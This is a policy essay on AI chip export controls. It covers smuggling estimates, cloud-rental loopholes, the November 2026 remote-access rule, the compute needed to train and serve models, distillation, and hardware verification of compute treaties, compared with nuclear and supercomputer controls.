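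The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on how much power each one draws. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the estimate to as many as 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt each. An H100 with its share of the server draws nearly 1.3 kilowatts, which would lower the total to about 1.2 million. If most of the chips were newer ones that need close to 2 kilowatts, the total would be about 750,000.

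In December the firm explained some of its evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). It wrote that manufacturers ship far more AI chips than it can find in data centers outside China. It also compared trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then on to China appears only in the Chinese figures. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China.

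The prices are more suspicious. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these probably contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026.

At $400,000 each, that $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each holds eight AI chips, the resulting 220,000 chips would draw around 280 to 390 megawatts, depending on the model. The public statistics therefore account for perhaps a quarter or less of the larger estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The rest could have arrived in earlier years or by other routes, and Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. For that part, however, outsiders have to trust data that the firm sells to subscribers. Some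 of the chips that seem to be missing may also be in warehouses, or in data centers that the firm has not found.

Nanos and colleagues call the public sources "infallible," which is too strong for customs data that mix AI servers with ordinary ones. There is still good evidence of large-scale smuggling, and it undermines the claim Jensen Huang had made for years as Nvidia's chief executive that no such evidence existed. Even 220,000 chips as fast as the H100 could carry out about seven training runs of 10^26 operations at once, if one organization had them all in suitable data centers.

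Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote use, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would raise American compute in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times. If the American total stayed the same, this would mean China's total fell by half, which is similar to Grunewald's estimate. The two estimates do not cover exactly the same things and may rely on some of the same data, so their agreement only modestly supports either one.

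Some advanced chips can reach China legally, under terms published in the Federal Register (2026) in January. The terms allow licensed exports to China and Macau of up to half the quantity that the maker ships to American customers. The buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. A government would probably not allow sales of weapons-grade uranium to a rival on such terms, and the comparison with uranium does not explain why it would allow these chip sales. Supporters of the sales argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner, and that it is better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

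### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without bringing them into China by renting time on chips in another country over the internet. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald. American officials also suspected it of smuggling, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies.

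The law had long treated renting differently from buying. In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) repeated that exporters needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the chips were going. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips and a Chinese company only rented them, the law did not count this as an export to the Chinese company. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 BIS opinion that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed the position in 2014, when few people expected rented computers to threaten national security.

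Renting AI chips remotely has no close match in uranium enrichment. Power companies pay foreign plants to enrich uranium, at a price set per separative work unit (SWU), which is somewhat like renting centrifuges. But the plant's operator runs the machines and decides how far to enrich the uranium, so a customer who ordered reactor fuel could not have the plant secretly produce weapons-grade material instead. The customer must also take delivery of a heavy, radioactive product, which crosses a border with export papers and is recorded in accounts that the IAEA checks.

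A company that rents chips writes its own instructions for them, and the owner of the data center may know little about what those instructions do. The trained model is a file. A model with 671 billion parameters, like DeepSeek-R1, takes up 671 gigabytes if each parameter is one byte, and sending it over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second would take about an hour and a half. The customer may not need to move the file, because people in China can use a model that runs in Malaysia, whereas uranium enriched in a foreign plant has to leave the plant before anyone can use it in a bomb.

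Renting does give a government more control than it has over smuggled chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. Rhodium Group considers a scenario in which the United States allows Chinese companies to rent compute only from large American cloud companies, which could watch for misuse and close accounts. The American lead would then shrink to between 3 and 5 times by 2030, because Chinese companies would have access to more compute. Closing an account would also not recover any weights the customer had already downloaded.

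### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, a new American rule extended the export controls on chips to remote use. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which was meant to make the controls on remote access consistent with those on shipping chips.

The rule requires a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule also applies if a data center's owner changes customers after buying the chips.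 Data centers that already provided a significant amount of compute to such companies have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Department considers the risk of smuggling through these countries higher than normal. American companies building data centers there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The license requirement resembles export controls on nuclear equipment, which also depend partly on where a buyer might send the goods next.

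The limit for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, too long for any company to train a model that large from one data center below the limit. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them.

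Smaller projects would still be possible. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for V3, the model from which it made R1, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which process as fast as H100s. That run would take about five months on 760 chips. A customer could also rent chips from several unconnected companies. This would not work well for a single training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would be enough to run many copies of a finished model.

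The rule's effect depends largely on whether data centers can tell who their customers are. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary that hides its parent, and the rule applies only when the seller has knowledge of the prohibited use. However, the rule requires data centers and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so that dispute may continue in court.

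The rule covers chips that leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A bill on remote access has passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. A uranium plant on US territory would be the easiest kind for the government to control, but a customer in Shanghai can use chips that stay in Texas.

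## What remains of chip controls once a model is trained

A state with enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb needs the same amount again for a second, because the uranium in the first bomb stays there until the explosion scatters it. But anyone who has a model's weights can make any number of copies without more training. Running the copies still takes chips, and how many depends on how much work the copies do.

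### Chips to train, hold and run one model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good example because DeepSeek has published the model's weights and the main facts about its training. According to The Decoder, the license lets anyone download it, and it was the largest open-weight model available when it was released. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives its size as 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion used for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

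By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Only the parameters in use count, so the main training run took about

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

This leaves out the later stages of training and some of the computation for long texts, so the true total is higher. It is still only about a tenth of the 10^26 operations in the earlier example. Under the same assumptions, 3,100 H100s could do it in 90 days.

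Memory is the limit on running a single copy. SemiAnalysis lists most of the weights as 4-bit numbers, which take half a byte each, and most of the rest as 8-bit, so the file is roughly 850 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them can hold a copy and still have enough memory to run it. The newer GB300 has about 288 gigabytes, so four are enough.

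The number of chips needed to serve many users depends on how many users each chip can serve. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through long programming tasks. The benchmark counts how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. For V4-Pro, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200. The table uses those figures and assumes that 5 percent of a million users are active at any moment, each with a task as demanding as a coding agent's.

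| Job | GB300 chips | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model once, in 90 days | 1,250 | 3,100 |
| Hold one copy | 4 | 8 |
| Run 10,000 agents at once | 170 | 7,100 |
| Serve a million users | 870 | 36,000 |
| Run a million agents at once | 17,000 | 710,000 |

The H200 figures for agents are probably too high, because Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself, while Nvidia tuned the GB300 system. The benchmark's makers warn that the older chip may have more room to improve. People who only chat with the model also need less computing power than a coding agent does. The GB300 figure looks reasonable, since SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes 384 agent sessions running on what appears to be a system of eight B300s, a similar chip, or 48 sessions per chip.

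A hospital, a company or a criminal group can therefore run a copy of V4-Pro on a single server. Running a million agents occupies about 14 times as many GB300s as the training run did, for as long as the agents work.

### Better algorithms

The compute in the table's training row will fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from test results between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, though the data were consistent with anything from five to 14 months.

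Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, or 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. At the central rate, about 1,400 of the same chips would be enough after three years, with a range from about 220 to about 5,400. A data center just under the limit in the American rule of November 2026, about 760 H100s, could reach the ability after roughly three and a half years, with a range from two to six years.

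This calculation may overstate the danger from small developers. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the historical gain came from changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. If so, a developer with few chips benefits less than average from new algorithms.

More recent estimates cover the price of running models, and they vary widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the price fell 13-fold a year. On a difficult science exam, a score of 75 percent cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The price of a new ability falls fastest at first, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after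 two years. Another summary from their research group, Epoch AI, gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Across more than 3,000 models, posted prices adjusted for quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed this rate by 0.49 log points, a large change given that the exclusion barely affects how the models rank. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models write many more tokens before they answer.

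These results are compatible because someone who wants a fixed exam score can switch to whichever new model reaches it most cheaply, while someone buying a model for real work often moves to a better one that runs for longer. Neither price measures compute directly, since prices also reflect competition, subsidies and faster chips. A country under export controls can copy a better algorithm, but it will not get the savings from chips it cannot buy.

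### Distillation

A developer can also save compute through distillation, using someone else's stronger model (the "teacher") to train its own (the "student"). *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents to show that the practice has spread from university experiments into industry.

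In one of these papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example was 5,000 tokens long, the whole set came to about 54 million tokens, and one pass through it took

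6 × 72 billion × 54 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 operations

A single H100 can do that many in less than a day, although the model is too large for one chip's memory. Alibaba had trained the original model on 18 trillion tokens, over 300,000 times as many. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach appeals to teams short of compute because they can keep the answer to an expensive query and train on it again.

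The saving depends on having a capable student model. Alibaba had to train Qwen2.5-72B before anyone could improve it with 10,750 examples. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had already responded to the same complaint at private talks in Chengdu in July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property,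 but made no firm commitments. Distillation is common elsewhere and is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese government documents reviewed by Reuters encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instruction to use American models for it.

Accounts differ on how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody in the story quantifies its contribution. The documents cannot settle the question either, because they show how widely Chinese teams distill but not how much worse their models would be without it. DeepSeek's published work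 on making models cheaper to run is evidence that engineering explains at least part of the progress.

Export controls on chips do not stop a customer from collecting a model's answers to train another model. The American developers have to prevent that themselves, by detecting suspicious accounts or filtering requests, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Chip controls can slow the student model's original training, but the teacher model's developer has already paid for most of the compute behind the answers.

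### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else needs compute to train it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a November issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backward from patches that had not yet reached users. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but anyone with the weights and a suitable server can now attempt it, and later rules on chip exports will not change that.

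How much warning other countries get depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In its own report, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the leading models, and slightly worse than that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the company's internal tests of agent work, V4-Pro approached Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. Developers tend to report benchmarks that favor their models, so the true gap may be larger. It may also have grown since. Bogaart and colleagues give Claude Fable 5.2 a record score on Epoch AI's general index of capability, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. The gap would be larger still if it included models that American companies have not released.

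V4-Pro also shows how a compute threshold can miss an important model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department used the same figure for its short-lived control on model weights. V4-Pro's main training run used a tenth of that.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object to judging danger by training compute. They note that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, on small computers with roughly one-fourteenth the computing power of an H200. They also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training software to recognize radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. They would instead judge systems of any size by what they can do in realistic tests. Their examples are good evidence that export limits on large chips cannot keep targeting software from an army, but weaker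 evidence about abilities that so far only very large models have, such as breaking into a well-protected network unaided.

### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States has tried to control computing power before, by restricting exports of supercomputers during and after the Cold War. Supercomputers could help other countries design nuclear weapons and missiles or break codes. In 1991 officials defined a supercomputer as any computer faster than 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and in 1994 they raised the threshold to 1,500.

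From 1996 the Clinton administration divided the world into groups. Close allies could buy almost anything, and a few countries, such as Iran, almost nothing. For a middle group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, exporters needed a license above these limits:

| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
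| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure and has since raised the new limit several times.

Officials raised the limits because ordinary machines kept reaching them. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as the first personal computer that the American government classed as a weapon. Buyers could also link cheap machines together. The US General Accounting Office (2000), in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, found that the controls were based on the speed of single computers and could not address groups of them. In 2003, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Power Macs to build the third-fastest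 supercomputer in the world.

Linking machines can be difficult, however. When the limit went up in 2002, the same office objected that some countries would be able to buy computers they had struggled to build. Manufacturers wanted the sales, so commercial pressure probably explains part of the increase. Gupta and Reddie see the same weakness in today's chip controls. They argue that the government had never specified which harms the limits were meant to stop, so it could easily drop its 2025 framework, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy, and then allow H200 sales to China.

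An export limit on computers can work only if it is set above the performance buyers can get anywhere and below the performance a dangerous task requires. Many of the tasks that worried officials in the 1990s needed a fixed level of performance. The United States had designed its first hydrogen bombs on machines far slower than a 1990s desktop, so once desktops were everywhere, no limit on faster computers could keep that ability from spreading. The same will happen to any AI ability that needs a fixed amount of computing power, and better algorithms will make it happen sooner by reducing the amount needed.

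The comparison is less damaging to chip controls in another respect, because the best chips are harder to replace with consumer hardware than they used to be. In 1999, manufacturers sold processors close to the best available by the million for offices and homes. A gaming card today has far less memory than a GB300 and much slower links to other chips, so even a large number of them is a poor substitute. Fewer companies make the best AI chips now than made the best processors then. Buyers have mainly got around current controls by smuggling or renting the restricted chips, which suggests that they have not found ordinary hardware good enough.

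### Why the leaders still need more chips

Better algorithms help every developer, including those with the most chips. A developer that needs only a third of the compute for a job can train an equally good model for less money or spend the same budget on a better one, and leading companies have done the latter. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run whose size it knows, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 50 times as many as V4-Pro's main run. Companies now reveal less about their models, so newer runs may have been larger.

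An AI ability can become cheap while the best available ability stays expensive. Unlike an old bomb, an old model may be of little use against a newer one, for example when one is used to attack a network and the other to defend it, so a state that can afford only old models will stay behind.

The supply of chips is also growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the number of agents the world's chips can run grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are especially good at running agents.

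In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of AI chip memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many agents the chips could support. If every chip ran today's most capable models day and night, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A full-time employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so this is roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In practice, the estimate is an upper limit, because companies also use chips for training and cannot always build data centers in time to house them.

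Running 1.9 billion agents on V4-Pro, at 57.5 agents per chip, would take about 33 million chips. Each of those chips could run only one to five agents on the most capable models. These figures come from a rough projection, but they suggest that a frontier model needs at least ten times as many chips per agent as V4-Pro. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have its full ability at once, but would need a great many chips to use it at scale.

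Chips for running models are already scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A government that uses a thousand chips to find flaws in a rival's software therefore can't use them for other work, such as training its next model or serving its companies.

### What chip controls can prevent, delay and limit

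Chip controls can prevent others from gaining an AI capability only while three conditions hold: training a model with that capability takes more chips than they can gather, no developer publishes such a model, and nobody steals the weights. Better algorithms weaken the first condition every year, and chip controls do not affect the other two. Controls on fissile material are more durable because the quantity needed for a bomb hardly changes and uranium, unlike model weights, cannot be copied. For AI, prevention depends at least as much on what the leading developers publish and how well they guard their weights as on chip controls.

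Delay is more realistic, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much to expect. Suppose that a leader has k times as much compute as a follower, and that the follower develops everything independently. Let a be the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year, and g the factor by which the follower's own compute grows. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

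delay in years = ln(k) / ln(a × g)

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a is about 2.8. You's growth rate for chip sales gives g = 2.5. With these values, doubling the American advantage over China from 6 times to 12, as Rhodium Group expects from strict enforcement, would lengthen the delay from 11 months to 15, a gain of about four months. With the slowest and fastest rates from Ho and colleagues, the gain would be between three and six months.

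DeepSeek estimated that it trailed by three to six months, well below the 11 months that the formula gives. Distillation and published research could explain part of the difference, since the formula assumes that the follower gets no help. The national totals are also slightly misleading, because several American companies share their country's chips and use many of them to serve customers, while V4-Pro used only a small part of China's. If followers can close most of the gap by other means, stricter enforcement may add fewer than four months to it.

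Whether gaining a few months justifies the controls depends on how people use the time. Defenders can repair software before attackers get an equally good model, which is the purpose of giving defenders early access. According to Rhodium Group, much of the American debate concerns AI systems that build their own successors without human help. Anthropic and others who favor strict controls think such systems may soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so a few months now would matter greatly. Opponents such as Jensen Huang expect these systems to be another step in ordinary progress, which would make those months little more valuable than any others.

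The case for chip controls is strongest when the aim is to limit scale. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Copying a trained model does not change those shares. If the chips in Li and Bye's projection were divided the same way, China could run about 190 million V4-Pro agents around the clock, and the United States nearly 1.4 billion. That is a large difference for work where more agents produce more results, such as AI research or checking all of a country's software for flaws. But 190 million agents would be enough for nearly any single military or intelligence task.

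The limit does little to constrain a small group. Running ten thousand V4-Pro agents takes about 170 GB300s, which a customer can rent. A single intrusion needs far fewer, as the low cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's test suggests.

For a state, the type of chip matters as well as the number. According to the table at the start of this section, an H200 does about 40 percent as much training work as a GB300 but runs only about 2 percent as many agents. Better software will probably narrow the gap in running agents. Even so, a government that sells H200s to a rival and withholds GB300s gives up much more of its advantage in training models than in running them.

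## What inspectors can tell apart at each level

A government can restrict its own chip exports without another country's agreement, but when rivals agree to limit a technology, each has to check that the other is complying. This is much easier at some levels of dual use than at others.

### Four predictions about arms control

Vaynman and Volpe start from a conflict between detecting violations and keeping secrets. An agreement must give inspectors enough access to reveal a serious violation, but no more than the inspected country will accept. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and governments will accept less when integration is high.

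From these two measures, Vaynman and Volpe derive four predictions, which they tested on 24 weapon technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Five of the technologies changed grades over time and count twice, which makes 29 cases:

| Distinguishability | Integration | Prediction | Cases | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Best prospects | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on space weapons before 1970 |
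| Low | Low | Possible with intrusive inspections | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| High | High | Possible with limited inspections or none | 16 | Agreements on all 16, though winners of wars imposed three of them on the losers |
| Low | High | Failure | 5 | No agreements on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space weapons after 1970, and a biological treaty without inspectors |

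States limited what inspectors saw of widely used weapons in several ways. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections, because intelligence services could recognize a warship under construction. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections, but only for a set period.

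Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. But they did the grading themselves, and could have decided some of it differently. They give chemical technology and modern biology identical grades, yet group chemicals with the low-integration technologies and biology with the high-integration ones. If they had swapped the two, the chemical treaty's inspectors and the biological treaty's lack of them would both have counted against the theory.

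Two of the four groups are also very small. The group with the worst prospects has five cases. One of them is motor vehicles, for which Vaynman and Volpe record no attempt at an agreement, so the lack of a treaty there is weak evidence that inspection problems prevent treaties.

They also hold politics constant. They claim that technology has a separate effect on whether states agree, not that it determines the outcome, and they suggest that power balances and domestic politics may matter more when the technology poses few obstacles. With so few cases, the size of the separate effect is hard to estimate.

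### Why they expect agreements on military AI to fail

Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges." They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. But they also expect armed forces and companies to use AI in so many other products that governments will fear what else such access might reveal. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same framework and likewise concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

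This forecast is about AI systems. Vaynman and Volpe's study leaves out means of production and components such as microprocessors, so it has no cases that resemble AI chips or data centers. Leaving them out was sensible, because states have rarely had much to gain from limiting such things, and counting the absence of treaties as evidence for the theory would have made it look stronger than it was. Yet the study grades nuclear technology by the capacity to produce fissile material, which is a means of production, and data centers can be graded in the same way.

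### Grading a model and a data center

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked very similar from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable test for the harm an AI system might do. An inspector with a complete copy of the system's weights would still not know whether the owner meant to use them for medical records or for targeting.

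A data center gets different grades on some of Vaynman and Volpe's attributes:

| Attribute | Trained model | Data center for frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | A file, which can be the same for both uses | A large site with heavy power and cooling equipment, but the same chips for both uses |
| Development pathway | Same methods and often the same starting weights | Same suppliers and builders |
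| Deployment pattern | Runs on any suitable computer | Fixed site that satellites can photograph, though not the work inside |
| Conversion speed | Minutes, with new instructions | Often years to build, but almost no time to switch to other work |
| Integration | High in both sectors | High in both sectors |

Military and civilian uses of the model are hard to tell apart on every attribute, and the model is highly integrated, so it belongs to the group with the worst prospects for a treaty. The data center is easy to find but hard to classify as military or civilian. If a treaty banned military training runs and allowed civilian ones, inspectors would have to examine the work the data center runs, and the data center would be in the same group as the model.

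A treaty could instead limit all training runs above a certain size, whoever ran them. Inspectors would need to know how much computing a site was doing, but not whom it was for. Data centers are large and slow to build, which would help inspectors. Inspections would have to cover civilian sites too, as in the missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964. The disadvantage is that the limit would apply to a company training a model for hospitals as well as to an army.

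The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and says countries compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories and energy. This is a strong objection to counting models but a weaker one to counting chips, since the IAEA has spent decades counting nuclear material, an input to weapons, instead of the weapons themselves.

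### Between missiles and biotechnology

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places frontier compute between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation that outsiders can observe, somewhat like a missile silo. But like a fermenter, the same cluster can serve several purposes, such as permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

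His test case is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what work they are doing. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilize its compute, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work.

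Daley therefore wants monitoring to separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, a property he calls "filterability." Inspectors would learn whether a site had complied with the agreement, and the inspected country could verify what the inspectors had collected, kept and shared. He thinks no one has yet shown that this can be done against a hostile state.

He also thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. AI can help inspectors detect a forbidden run, but it can also extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when a country handed them over. A country that fears this will provide less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

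Daley takes his historical example from the test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

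The cycle Daley describes is plausible, but better monitoring does not always start it. Improved satellites helped make the missile agreements of the 1970s possible, probably because countries could use them to count silos without anyone entering a base. The danger seems greatest when inspectors need cooperation from inside a site, as they would to check a training run. Daley also assumes that both countries want warning of the other's progress, but a country that expects a lasting advantage from getting ahead may not want to give its rival any warning.

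### What hardware checks can do now

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rates how close each is to use. These are some of the ratings:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, rough monitoring of power use, cloud companies' billing records, analysis of trade data |
| Near term | Software that estimates a chip's location, registries of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
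| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters of operations on each chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically |

Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Counters on chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so a treaty that relied on them might have to wait five and a half to eight years. The ratings come from published research, not from trials against a government trying to cheat.

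The tools that are ready have limits. Software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone could miss a considerable amount of undeclared computing, and that further checks can reduce that amount. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes site inspections as established but invasive, and remote video inspections as invasive only during setup.

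Cankaya's June 2026 draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes something close to what Daley wants. Devices on a data center's network cables record what goes in and out. The owner keeps the records, and the inspectors receive only hashes, short codes that would no longer match if someone altered the records. Later, the inspectors pick some records at random. The owner takes these into a sealed room, where computers repeat the work and output only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. The system could use existing chips and off-the-shelf parts, but it would need guards, cameras and physical inspections.

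Sampling can work well even if inspectors open very few records. Suppose that they open one in a thousand and that a cheater has run 1,000 forbidden jobs. The chance that they open at least one of the forbidden records is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent

With 5,000 forbidden jobs, it is more than 99 percent. This assumes that the records are complete and that the computers correctly identify forbidden jobs. Checking also takes time. A three-month training run leaves time for an investigation, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

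The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. An April 2026 article in Lawfare argues that cryptography would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without revealing secrets, because one side can prove the result of a computation while keeping the data private. Such proofs could help at a declared site, but they cannot show that no undeclared site exists.

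### Finding undeclared data centers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes finding hidden data centers as the part of verification most likely to fail. Inspectors can watch declared sites and track new chips, because few factories make those chips. Finding chips that already exist gets harder as the number needed for a violation falls.

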